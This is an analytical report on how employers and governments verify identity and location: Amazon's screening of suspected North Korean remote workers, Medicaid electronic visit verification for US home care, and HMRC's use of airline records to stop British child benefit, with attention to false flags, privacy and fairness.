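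The accounts of the Amazon case don't mention AI, but other false remote workers use it to get through hiring. Biometric Update reports that the security company ESET found them altering photos for profiles and résumés and swapping faces live in video interviews. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how another security company, Nisos, infiltrated a group that relied on AI in interviews and on an American laptop farm. An Amazon security executive told DiMolfetta that applicants also use AI to make false work histories harder to spot (*Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*, 2026).

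Once such an impostor has the job, stronger logins don't help much. Amazon's login system requires a trusted device, a physical security key and a PIN, but an accomplice beside the laptop can plug in the key.

### Why the 1,800 blocked applications don't give an error rate

Amazon blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants between April 2024 and December 2025, and the number it detected grew by 27% per quarter in 2025, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800*. A year later, DiMolfetta put the total at nearly 3,900. The average therefore rose from about 90 a month in the first period to about 175 a month over the following year. The rise could come from more attempts, better detection or more false flags.

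These figures come from screening job applications and don't measure how well keystroke delay works. According to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, an AI model screens for links to nearly 200 "high-risk institutions", anomalies across applications and geographic inconsistencies, and people then check the results.

Calculating the false rejection rate requires knowing how many honest people applied and how many of them Amazon mistook for North Koreans. Amazon has published neither number, and its published total of 1,800 blocks is consistent with very different numbers of mistakes. If 2 million honest people applied and 600 of the blocks were mistakes, the false rejection rate would be only 0.03%, but a third of the people Amazon blocked would be innocent. If only 18 were mistakes, 1% of those blocked would be innocent.

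Amazon may not know how many genuine applicants it has rejected by mistake. A bank that stops a genuine payment usually hears from the customer, but a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason, and nothing that happens later reveals the mistake. Similar information is missing for the delay alarm, since Amazon described one success without saying how many workers it monitored or how many other alarms it investigated.

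Some of the screening signals are likely to flag mostly immigrants. Schmidt told Kell (2025), in *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*, that North Korean applicants tend to put a plus sign before their phone number, which most Americans don't. They also struggle with English idioms and articles, and they list foreign schools and employers that are hard to check. An engineer who grew up in Seoul or Warsaw could show all of these signs, since they all come from having lived abroad.

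The FBI says that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks of generating false positives" that harm legitimate employees and shut out qualified applicants. It also advises against relying on lists of names that North Koreans have used, since this can hurt victims of identity theft. If an impostor has used someone's name at ten companies, all ten might refuse to interview the real person.

Yet the same notice recommends verifying identity continuously throughout employment by combining many weak behavioral signals. The FBI's safeguard is to calibrate carefully against observed outcomes, but an employer can't do this if it never finds out which rejected applicants were honest.

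### What it costs to monitor every employee

A delay check can work from a few keystroke arrival times, without recording which keys anyone pressed, and the employer can delete those times after a few days. But Kell reports that Amazon also looks for suspicious patterns of computer use and at the quality of the work after it hires someone.

In December 2024, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined a real-estate company 40,000 euros for excessive monitoring. The company's software counted an employee as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement, and the company could deduct that time from pay if the employee didn't make it up. The software also took regular screenshots, and the company continuously filmed its staff with sound. The CNIL objected that people also work away from the computer, for example in meetings and on the phone, so the inactivity measurements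 were unreliable.

In a much larger case, the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's French warehouses, 32 million euros in December 2023, partly over video surveillance. The main dispute was about the scanners workers use to process parcels. One indicator recorded an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Others recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes and of more than ten minutes. Amazon kept the data and the resulting statistics for 31 days. The CNIL found that such precise measurement could force workers to justify every short break.

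Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The fine reflects the regulator's interpretation of the law, and a court may interpret it differently.

Both decisions concerned productivity, and looking for an impostor is a stronger reason to collect data than counting pauses. The decisions still matter for identity checks because the raw data can be the same. If a security team keeps a log of keystroke times for a month, someone could quickly use it to produce the real-estate company's inactivity report. Checking the delay without ever storing those times would prevent this.

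British guidance leads to a similar design. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Under the guidance, employers must have a lawful basis, tell workers what they monitor and why, and choose the least intrusive means that achieves the purpose. They must also assess the risks before starting any monitoring that is likely to be high-risk, such as keystroke monitoring. Workers expect more privacy at home than at the workplace, according to the guidance.

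Disclosing the delay check would do little to help impostors fake their location, so the usual objection to such openness is weak here. A worker in China who knows about the check still can't make a signal cross the Pacific faster. The worker could pay someone in America to do the typing, but that would make the scheme more expensive and add a witness.

### Checking people in person and controlling where laptops go

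An employer could instead check a new employee's face and documents in person once, before granting access. This prevents the employee from using a face swap, as they could on a video call. It would probably have stopped the Amazon contractor too, unless the people running the scheme could send someone who matched the stolen identity.

Some schemes can get past in-person checks. According to the FBI, North Korean workers pay Americans to attend interviews, verify false identities and give fingerprints. The United States and ten allied countries issued a joint alert about the problem in July 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting impostors, says the alert lists in-person interviews as a stronger check but warns that stand-ins may appear in person too. A stand-in has to show their face and risk arrest, so in-person checks should still deter many schemes.

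Controlling where laptops are shipped is weaker on its own. A rule against sending laptops abroad would not have helped in the Amazon case, because the laptop went to Arizona, where the worker claimed to live. An employer can look for several laptops going to one address, but Chapman's 309 jobs were spread over many companies, and each might have sent only one or two. The FBI says the schemes now use more laptop farms with fewer laptops in each, which makes this check even less useful. Handing over the laptop in person to someone with matching documents is better, but only because it is another identity check.

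| Deception | In-person check at hiring | Shipping only to a verified US address | Delay monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker abroad uses a generated face and an American host | Catches it | Misses it if the host's address passes | May catch it |
| Worker abroad sends a paid stand-in with convincing documents | May miss it | Misses it if the stand-in's address passes | May catch it |
| Real employee passes the work to a freelancer abroad | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it |
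| Real employee passes the work to someone nearby | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Real employee secretly leaves the work to an AI agent on the laptop | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The third row is the best argument for some monitoring after hiring. An employer can begin by checking the device for unapproved remote-control programs, which reveals less about the employee than a record of their typing. The FBI lists AnyDesk and TeamViewer among the common ones. Some workers instead attach a small box that relays keystrokes and the screen image over the internet. The laptop can detect this box as an ordinary keyboard and monitor, so checking for keystroke delay may help when a software search finds nothing.

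Ordinary security software can also catch an impostor without estimating anyone's identity. ITPro reports that the security company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker who had passed its background checks, and caught him when he began loading malware soon after receiving the company's computer. Such software wouldn't catch an impostor who just does the job and collects the salary.

In-person checks also raise fairness problems. The FBI suggests that employers could ask for a US passport, but many citizens don't have one and lawful immigrants can't get one. US work authorization rules generally let employees choose which of the accepted documents to show. Traveling to a distant office is also hard for some disabled people and carers, though a company could send someone to them or use a local notary. Unlike a false flag from a daily score, an in-person check happens once, at a time the applicant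 knows about, with someone there who can sort out a mistake.

Amazon also treats its requirement to work in the office as a security measure. Schmidt told Kell that it is very hard to hide behind another person's identity there, and that impostors write noticeably worse code in the office than they do remotely. Daily attendance would expose most of the handovers in the table, but someone who works from home because of a disability could lose their job as a result. A short in-person meeting once or twice a year would catch fewer impostors, but far more people could attend.

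## Location and identity checks in home care for disabled people in the United States

Home care workers work in private homes, where no manager can see whether they showed up. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, covers home care for more than 5 million people, according to KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires states to check these visits electronically, which is called electronic visit verification.

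The system was built to verify visits, not to catch AI impostors, and it often identifies a worker only by an ID number and a registered phone. It is still useful evidence about behavioral identity scoring because it compares each visit with a baseline of places and times. Much of that baseline comes from a service plan, in which a case manager sets the recipient's hours and sometimes the places where a worker may help. This baseline changes only when an official approves it, whereas a learned baseline can gradually adapt when someone's life changes.

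### What the law requires and what states added

For each visit, the system must record six facts:

- the type of service
- the person who received it
- the person who provided it
- the date
- the location
- the times at which it began and ended

In 2018, Congress extended states' deadline for requiring these checks to January 2020 for personal care, such as help with washing and dressing. The deadline for home health care, such as nursing, was January 2023. If a state doesn't comply, the federal government pays up to one percentage point less of the cost of these services.

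The law doesn't require GPS. Recording where a visit starts and stops is enough, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. A worker can meet the requirement by calling from a phone at the recipient's home. But CMS lets states collect more data to control fraud.

According to a summary of *Electronic Visit Verification*, a report by the research institute Data & Society, state policies and software design introduced far more invasive features than the law required. Many of the features that people object to are among these additions. Ohio issued smartphones that recorded the worker's GPS position. Some systems check whether the worker is inside a geofence, a permitted zone around an address, when clocking in and out. Others use voice recognition to confirm that the right worker and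 recipient are present.

### One visit from clock-in to payment

For *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021) interviewed 12 disabled care recipients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas, whose accounts show how an ordinary visit can go wrong.

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair gets help from 8 a.m. to noon. When her worker arrives, he opens an app or calls a number, enters his ID and often hers, and presses a key to start the shift. If she urgently needs the toilet, she may have to wait while he clocks in, because a late clock-in can disrupt the record for the whole shift.

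The software checks the time against the schedule, and the phone's number or position against the registered one. One worker told the researchers that she had to be within 100 feet (30 meters) of a very specific location.

At 11 a.m. the worker and the woman go to a clinic 5 km away, where the shift ends. The worker clocks out and enters a code for the service, and the woman may have to sign or speak into the phone. If nobody has registered the clinic as an approved location, the software flags the visit as an exception.

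At an agency, office staff then clear the exception, but if the woman hires her own workers, the worker usually has to correct the entry himself. *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument* (Wachira and Kiriama, 2026) describes how agencies clear exceptions in software from the company Axxess. An employee selects a reason code, types a signature and clicks a button, and the visit counts as verified.

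An exception that nobody clears can delay payment or lead the state to deny it. Iowa's health department planned to issue warnings and let providers fix errors before it began denying payments. Massachusetts planned to start automatically rejecting faulty claims in July 2026 at the earliest. One recipient told Miller and colleagues that location errors delayed her workers' pay by one to three weeks. The median wage for this work was about $13 an hour in 2020, so a delay that long can cause a worker to miss a rent payment.

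### Why going out causes exceptions

Several recipients had service plans that let workers help them anywhere, but the software still required some shifts to begin and end at home. If one worker's shift ends at 2 p.m. while the recipient is at her job, the next worker can't simply take over there. Recipients could ask to add approved places, but approval was slow, and some feared the state would turn them down if they asked for too many.

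States differ in how strictly they check location. OnLabor's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients* reports that some flag every location outside the home, while others let people enter planned destinations in advance. In a 2020 survey it cites, recipients reported leaving home less often for fear of breaking the geofence rules. Entering destinations in advance reduces flags, but it also gives the system a list of the recipient's friends, doctors and places of worship.

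Schedules cause similar trouble. Before the electronic system, a client still at a church event could call her worker and ask her to come an hour later. The worker told Miller and colleagues that coming later now would make her look inconsistent. A worker with four clients a day who starts 20 minutes late may also be late for all four, so one traffic jam can cause four exceptions.

The system fits live-in carers worst because they don't make visits. One mother in Ohio looks after her daughter around the clock and often takes her to a relative's trailer an hour's drive away. She expected to have to correct the record every time. According to *CMS Guidance Addresses Significant EVV Questions*, a summary by the association of state disability directors (NASDDDS), federal guidance from 2019 exempts carers who live with the recipient but lets states include them. Mateescu (2024) argues in *Working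 against the Clock* that the system also became a way to separate paid from unpaid care more finely, but a parent who gets up at night to turn a child in bed can't easily say which kind of care that is.

A voice identity check sometimes failed to pick up the voice of a recipient with a speech impairment, much as a typing system might reject someone with a tremor. A worker who was legally blind and deaf in one ear couldn't use the system effectively and lost her job. The woman she worked for said officials never tried to find an alternative.

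For a few people, the checks posed a physical danger. One recipient, whose attacker was still stalking her, had used a post office box to keep her address secret, but the system required her real address. A worker living in a women's shelter quit because she didn't want the app on her phone.

These interviews can't show how common such problems are. Miller and colleagues recruited partly through disability groups and unions, which people with complaints are more likely to join, and did only one interview in Texas. Mateescu, in *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021), interviewed advocates, activists and 20 workers and recipients across the country, who were probably also more likely than most to have complaints. She found that monitoring had a chilling effect on disabled and older people's daily lives. The finding is believable despite the small samples, because much of the harm follows directly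 from the rules. A system that is set up to treat home as the expected location will flag people who go out, even if the GPS works perfectly.

### The case for checking visits

Home care fraud can hurt recipients as well as taxpayers. If a worker bills for a shift without turning up, the recipient may spend the day in bed without food. In 2024, a home health agency's co-owner was convicted of defrauding Massachusetts's Medicaid program of at least $100 million. The trade magazine HomeCare (2026) reported on December 1 that Minnesota had charged two people over an alleged $2.7 million fraud.

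Even critics of the system often support a basic check. An Ohio recipient told Miller and colleagues that neither workers nor clients minded calling in to report the start of a shift, since the call also protected honest workers from accusations, but she objected to GPS. Another recipient's 90-year-old neighbor had Alzheimer's disease and couldn't remember whether his aide had come, so his daughter used the electronic record to find out.

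Some evidence suggests that the checks deter fraud. State fraud units won 298 convictions involving personal care attendants in fiscal year 2024, down from an average of well over 400 a year between 2015 and 2022, according to KFF. Attendants' share of the units' convictions also fell, from 43% to 36%, so a general decline in prosecutions can't fully explain the drop. But convictions are a poor measure of fraud, because better records could have raised the number by making cases easier to prove, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities.

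The Congressional Budget Office projected savings of $290 million over ten years, or about $6 a year for each of the 4.8 million people affected. One recipient estimated that clocking in and out took three to four minutes per shift. At the median wage, that time is worth 65 to 87 cents, so seven to nine shifts would offset a year's savings for that person. This comparison leaves out both the benefit of care that workers would otherwise have skipped and the cost of correcting exceptions.

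Audits have found large gaps in visit records. New York's comptroller identified $14.5 billion in personal care payments without the required verification. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Kansas's Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* (2024) found that Kansas didn't require workers to record all home visits in its system. A visit without a record may still have taken place, so neither finding measures fraud.

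### A Massachusetts agency with exceptions on most visits

Wachira and Kiriama analyzed 15,172 visits by one Massachusetts agency between January and May 2026. The software had flagged 12,683 of them (83.6%) with GPS exceptions.

A flag this common is almost worthless as evidence, because it can multiply the probability that a visit is fraudulent by at most 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.836), even if the software catches every fraud. If 5% of the agency's visits were fraudulent and the software flagged all of them, 94% of its flags would still be on genuine visits.

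A wider geofence would reduce the flags. Among the 4,983 visits with a recorded distance, the median clock-in was 391 meters from the patient's address, so a fence of that radius would accept half of them. It would also accept a worker who clocks in from a car down the street and drives away, which staff at another agency told Wachira and Kiriama some workers do. A 30-meter fence makes this harder but penalizes workers whose phones wrongly place them in the building next door. Recipients in the earlier interviews said such errors had delayed pay.

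Wachira and Kiriama interpret many of the anomalies as fraud. Some pairs of visits implied travel at 87 to 230 miles per hour, which they call mathematical proof that someone fabricated the locations. That claim is too strong, because a car can reach 87 miles per hour, and a wrong clock-in time or an outdated GPS position could make a genuine trip look impossibly fast. They also found that the agency entered visits in bulk on Fridays. A worker who enters visits from the office may record the office's position for a visit that took place in someone's home.

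Their most suspicious finding was that one employee recorded 1,304 of 1,441 visits, including skilled nursing visits, as lasting exactly eight minutes. Real care varies much more in length. An investigator could find this pattern from the start and end times alone, without location data.

Only 3,333 visits ended up unverified, so at least 9,350 of the flagged visits were cleared. Axxess and WellSky, another software company, confirmed that agencies can change flagged visits to verified before the state receives the data. One agency reported 96% compliance after clearing its exceptions this way. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that office staff are diligent about clearing exceptions. It doesn't show how many visits took place or how many honest workers had to explain themselves.

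Wachira and Kiriama recommend hardware that proves the worker is inside the patient's home, along with supervised enrollment in biometric checks. This would stop workers from clocking in from the car. But a device fixed to the home can't confirm help a worker gives at an office or a clinic, so recipients who go out would need another exception.

### The fraud drives of 2025 and 2026

Pressure on states has grown quickly. In January 2026, CMS announced that it would withhold at least $515 million a quarter from Minnesota until the state met federal requirements on fraud. By then Minnesota had begun its own crackdown, with a plan that included a pause on new providers in 13 high-risk services, unannounced inspections, and more use of data analytics and AI to review claims before paying them.

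Automated claim review has the same weakness as a geofence if its baseline is too simple. In February, CMS released data on spending by provider and suggested they could reveal unusual billing. KFF warns that the data put all personal care under one heading, whether a visit lasts 20 minutes or a whole day. A scoring system that relied on such data could flag an agency only because its clients need a lot of help. ADvancing States' *Medicaid HCBS Program Integrity Strategies* (2026), a brief written with two associations of state officials, also urges states to account for people who need support around the clock.

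Manual corrections are also attracting suspicion. Slides by the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026) quote a report in which CMS encourages Maine to investigate providers with unusually many manually entered or adjusted visits. Such records are a reasonable place to look for fraud. At the Massachusetts agency, five employees accounted for half of all manual time adjustments.

An agency's correction rate also depends on how its clients live. Suppose 20% of visits to people with jobs need a correction, compared with 2% of visits to people who rarely leave home. An agency that serves only the first group will have ten times the correction rate of one that serves only the second, and will look more suspicious even if both are honest. The agency could lower its rate by asking clients to stay home during shifts or by turning away people with busy lives. States could reduce this incentive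 by comparing agencies whose clients are similar and by not counting corrections for documented trips.

The software company Netsmart (2026) reports that states are examining geofence data more closely. The federal inspector general is studying how complete the visit records are and how states use them to fight fraud. The study would be much more useful if it also counted how many records flagged as exceptions were for genuine visits.

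### Designs that record less

The 2019 federal guidance gives states three options for visits that take place partly outside the home. The table also includes the older method of calling from a landline.

| What the system records | What the state learns | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A call from the recipient's landline at the start and end | The worker was at the home at those times | A shift can't start or end elsewhere |
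| The exact location at the start and end | Two places per visit | One of them may be a clinic or a friend's home |
| "Home" or "community" | Only the label | The software company may still hold the exact location |
| The location only while at home, plus times for the whole visit | When the worker was at the home | The worker has to check in again on entering the home |

Illinois preferred landlines, and recipients there who used the app said it didn't yet track them by GPS. Even without GPS, the system was inflexible. Several Illinois interviewees said workers had to sign out before taking a client anywhere and sign in again on arrival or back at home. These extra steps gave workers more chances to forget one and lose pay.

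California planned to go further by having the worker and the recipient each enter the time and place on a website, without any tracking. Disability Scoop's *Feds Weigh In On Medicaid Caregiver Check-In Mandate* reports that the 2019 guidance ruled this out. CMS's reason was that web timesheets alone give the state no confirmation it can audit. The objection is fair, since a worker could pressure a client into approving false hours, or the two could cheat together. But GPS wouldn't stop them from cheating together either, if the worker visited briefly and claimed a full shift.

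Manual entry can also be an accommodation for a disability. One autistic recipient told Miller and colleagues that her care had improved because her workers' hours were entered by computer, and that she would be "falling apart" if she had to use the phone system. If states treat every manual entry as a warning sign, people like her will look suspicious for using the only method that works for them.

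The interviewees proposed less ambitious changes than California's: a grace period of 5 to 15 minutes at each end of a shift, an easier way to correct typing errors, and permission for workers to stay logged in during trips. All three would prevent exceptions without collecting more data.

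## Travel records and British child benefit, 2024 to 2026

In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for thousands of families because it had no record of them coming home from a trip. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, and a parent who moves abroad usually loses it. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, which compared them with airline passenger records. If the records suggested that a parent had spent more than 12 weeks abroad, HMRC stopped the payments, and the family had to prove that it lived in the UK.

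This was data matching to check residence, not identity scoring. The parents' identities were not in doubt, and the match used a simple rule about dates rather than a machine-learned score. The case is useful because an auditor published the errors, which is unusual. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report to Parliament by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives the outcomes of nearly 28,000 matches.

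### How a short trip became a suspected move abroad

Child benefit payments to a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can continue for years, because a parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year this way. It put all fraud and error in child benefit at £270 million, or 2% of spending.

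Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office before departure. These records show who intended to travel, so someone who cancels at the last minute may appear to have left. Border officers' records of arrivals could have corrected some mistakes, but they weren't on the systems the Home Office uses for data sharing. Until late 2025 the matching covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry appeared to still be in France.

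Unlike an impossible-travel rule, the match needed only one departure record and no recorded return in the next 12 weeks. The Home Office warned HMRC that this couldn't prove where anyone lived.

In the pilot, experienced HMRC staff therefore checked each match against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a parent had kept a job in the UK, staff dropped the case and the payments continued.

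### What HMRC changed after the pilot

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 and began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The first rollout started in August 2025, and by October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Employment check | Before payments stopped | At the end of the enquiry |
| Travel records searched | Previous 12 months | Previous five years |
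| Questions for parents who had flown to Europe | 14 | 73 |

HMRC moved the employment check because the experienced officers it had planned to use weren't available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and considered the check too complicated for them to do first. Opening fewer cases would also have solved the staffing problem, without stopping the benefits of people whose jobs were in HMRC's own records.

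HMRC had a better reason for sending the longer form. Under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU, some parents who move to Europe can keep their child benefit, and HMRC needed more information to identify them. But it never tested the 14-page letter, and it sent it to everyone who had traveled to a country in the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality. Families had to find return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. HMRC believes most of the claimants got this version, though it couldn't tell the auditors how many.

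Nobody planned the five-year search. HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun.

No single senior official was responsible for the scheme. Staff agreed on the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025, but HMRC did not tell the cross-government board that reviews such data sharing. The board recommended the wider rollout based on the pilot, so it had assessed a procedure whose main safeguard HMRC was about to remove.

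### Why 54% and 38% are hard to compare

The National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the employment check cleared.

| Result by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
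| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

The fall from 54% to 38% may overstate the loss of accuracy because HMRC also changed what counted as proof. After complaints in October 2025, it let parents confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. Its late employment check was also less thorough than the pilot's and tended to favor the claimant. Some of the people HMRC cleared may have moved abroad.

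There are errors in the other direction too. HMRC ended payments to people who never replied, and some of them may have missed the letter. In a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gives newer totals of about 14,400 eligible claimants and 9,300 (39%) ineligible. The ineligible total was 9,600 in February, before HMRC included the results of most of the reviews claimants had requested.

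Early counts were even less reliable. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that by the end of December, HMRC had confirmed more than 17,000 families as eligible and only about 4% as ineligible. But eligible families have good reason to reply quickly, while people who have emigrated may not reply at all, so HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. Marks's later table gives the December count of eligible families as 12,800, with no explanation for the change. In November, by contrast, HMRC had overestimated the ineligible share, telling the Cabinet Office that it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible.

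The number of eligible people who lost their payments is the more useful figure for families. In the pilot, 1,411 of 3,656 people (39%) were eligible but lost their payments, so even the version that HMRC considered a success wrongly stopped many payments. In the first rollout, the figure was 14,156 of 23,794 (59%). The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, mentions only "over 8000" eligible claimants. That number seems to leave out the 5,327 people whom the late employment check cleared, even though their payments had also stopped.

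If HMRC had removed those 5,327 before stopping anyone's payments, 49% of the remaining cases would have been ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. The missing check therefore accounts for about half of the difference between the two stages. Easier proof and the longer search may account for the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Why a longer look-back flags more families

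Neither department has published the share of trips that lack a return record, so suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.5%. If gaps occur independently, the chance that a family has at least one after *n* trips is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 1% after two trips and 4.9% after ten.

| Trips a year | Chance of a gap in 12 months | Chance of a gap in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
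| 6 | 3.0% | 14.0% |

A parent who flies out every other month to see relatives would have about a one in seven chance of a gap in their travel records over five years. Immigrants and people with a partner abroad are more likely to have a gap, even if the records are equally accurate for everyone.

A longer look-back also catches more people who really left, because someone who emigrated four years ago may still be claiming. But an old gap is weaker evidence about where a parent lives today. Later trips can often show that a parent returned, since nobody can fly out of the UK a second time without having come back. HMRC doesn't seem to have checked for later trips consistently. In The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child*, a university lecturer says she lost her benefit over a flight to Mexico in March 2024 that she never took. She had since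 left and re-entered the country three times, but HMRC told her it didn't have that information.

Old trips are also harder to disprove. In October 2025, another mother in the same article had to show that she hadn't gone to Portugal two years earlier, when she had been seriously ill. Some enquiries concerned children born after the parent had supposedly emigrated. The longer search made these cases more likely, and checking the child's date of birth would have removed them.

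However, HMRC told the National Audit Office that it didn't notice the longer search because the share of claimants matched was about the same in the pilot and the rollout. If false gaps had grown nearly fivefold, as in the example, that share should probably have risen. Perhaps later trips closed many of the old gaps. The auditors didn't measure the effect or assess the quality of the travel data, so the size of the problem is unknown.

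The question is still open, because Marks now proposes extending the search period to make up for savings that fell short of HMRC's forecast. He promises to exclude absences that began before the family's claim and to take steps to avoid investigating people again for the same risk. Better records would help more than these safeguards. If only 0.1% of trips lacked a return record, someone who took ten trips would have about a 1% chance of a gap, the same as someone who took two trips when 0.5% lacked one.

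### Coming home through Dublin

In Northern Ireland, the missing records were a predictable result of geography. Many people there use Dublin Airport, which has cheaper and more frequent flights and is less than two hours from Belfast by bus. There are no passport checks at the land border, so any parent who flies out of Belfast and returns through Dublin leaves a British record of the departure but not of the return.

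The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother, whom it calls Maria, who took a short break in Italy, where she was born. She left from Belfast on May 19, 2025 and came back through Dublin. In October, HMRC wrote that she had left more than eight weeks earlier and that it had "no record of your return". Claimants can usually keep the benefit for up to eight weeks abroad, while the Home Office used 12 weeks for its matches. HMRC stopped her payments and asked for three months of bank statements, hospital records and a letter from her child's school.

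HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland, and according to Marks, 744 of the parents involved, or 90%, were eligible. In the rest of the UK, about 60% were eligible.

The pilot should have revealed this. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), an HMRC director general estimated that the pilot had included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland and said this might have been too few for the problem to show. That explanation is weak, because sorting the results by region would have shown the difference. If 90% of those 140 parents were eligible, there would have been 126 eligible parents, compared with about 64 at the pilot's average rate.

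HMRC has since excluded parents in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland from the checks. At first it also excluded those who travel elsewhere, but it brought them back in April 2026 because they were ineligible about as often as people in the rest of the UK. Someone who repeats Maria's journey could therefore still be flagged, unless HMRC first uses a payslip to clear them.

### Stopping payment before asking

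HMRC stopped each family's payments on the day it opened an enquiry, before the parent could explain. It had done the same in similar small checks, and it felt the pilot's high share of ineligible claims justified doing so again. In an internal document that The Detail obtained, officials added that a suspension had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility".

Stopping payments before parents replied made some sense, because few people in the pilot accepted HMRC's invitations to a telephone interview, and a parent living in Spain has little reason to answer a letter that could end the payments. But HMRC could have set a deadline and stopped the money only when it passed.

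A month's notice would have cost fairly little. Child benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child at 2026–27 rates. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. That is 2% to 3% of the rollout's total savings, which HMRC put at £60 million, and HMRC could have tried to recover the payments. Most of the 14,400 eligible families could have kept their income while they answered. HMRC had time to ask because it was deciding about small, regular payments, whereas a bank may have only seconds to stop a suspicious transfer.

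The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that a father from Devon who had gone to Ireland for his sister's funeral was told by phone that reinstatement could take ten weeks after he sent his documents. Over ten weeks, a family with two children would go without about £450. HMRC later backdated the payments, but families couldn't use that money to buy food while they waited. By the end of December, HMRC had finished 93% of the enquiries about eligible families, leaving roughly 1,000 of them waiting into the new year.

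HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. That may keep the suspensions outside the rules on automated decisions, but the human involvement gave parents little protection because the temporary staff opened cases without the employment records that would have cleared thousands of them.

### Savings, yield and compensation

The scheme found many people who were no longer entitled to the benefit. HMRC estimates that the pilot prevented about £15 million in wrong payments. It projected savings of £366 million over five years, or about £14 for every pound spent. The government usually expects at least £3. HMRC found the claimant ineligible in 61% of the pilot's enquiries, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks and about 40% in earlier checks on tax credits. The rate fell to 39% in the first rollout, below that of the other child benefit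 checks.

The savings estimates deserve some caution. The £60 million from the first rollout comes to about £6,300 for each of the 9,500 claims HMRC expected to be ineligible, more than four years of benefit for one child. The total therefore depends on how long HMRC assumes the wrong payments would have continued. The £60 million is also less than half the £128 million HMRC had expected for the year, and the accounts don't yet include the cost of repairing the process.

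HMRC points out that few people complained and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each. Fewer than one in 250 eligible families received anything. But parents had to show financial loss or distress, and many who had just spent weeks collecting bank statements may not have wanted to start another claim. The complaint figures also cover all of HMRC's child benefit checks and don't show how many complaints were about this one. The 22,500 phone calls HMRC handled, almost one for every enquiry, are better evidence of how much trouble the scheme caused.

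### The repairs and the second rollout

HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October 2025, two to four weeks after the problems became clear. It trained the new staff to do a simpler employment check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also apologized, gave families four more weeks to reply and set up a team to take their calls.

The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. HMRC now checks employment first and gives parents a month to reply before it suspends payments. If it suspends them, parents have another month before HMRC makes a decision. The initial form has 15 questions, and parents need two kinds of evidence instead of four. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. This should prevent many false gaps, but it also means HMRC's check covers more of people's journeys.

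By July 27, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which he presents as an improvement on the first rollout's 39%. But the first rollout's share was also about half without the people whom the employment check cleared, so that check may account for the whole improvement. The new share could also rise as more enquiries close, because ineligible cases took the longest to close in 2025.

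The greater improvement is that a wrong flag now means some paperwork for most eligible parents instead of weeks of lost income. Parents without an employer still do more of that paperwork. Employees can pass the check through their PAYE records without knowing about it, but PAYE doesn't cover the self-employed or people who aren't in paid work, so a parent who stays at home with a baby has to answer the letter.

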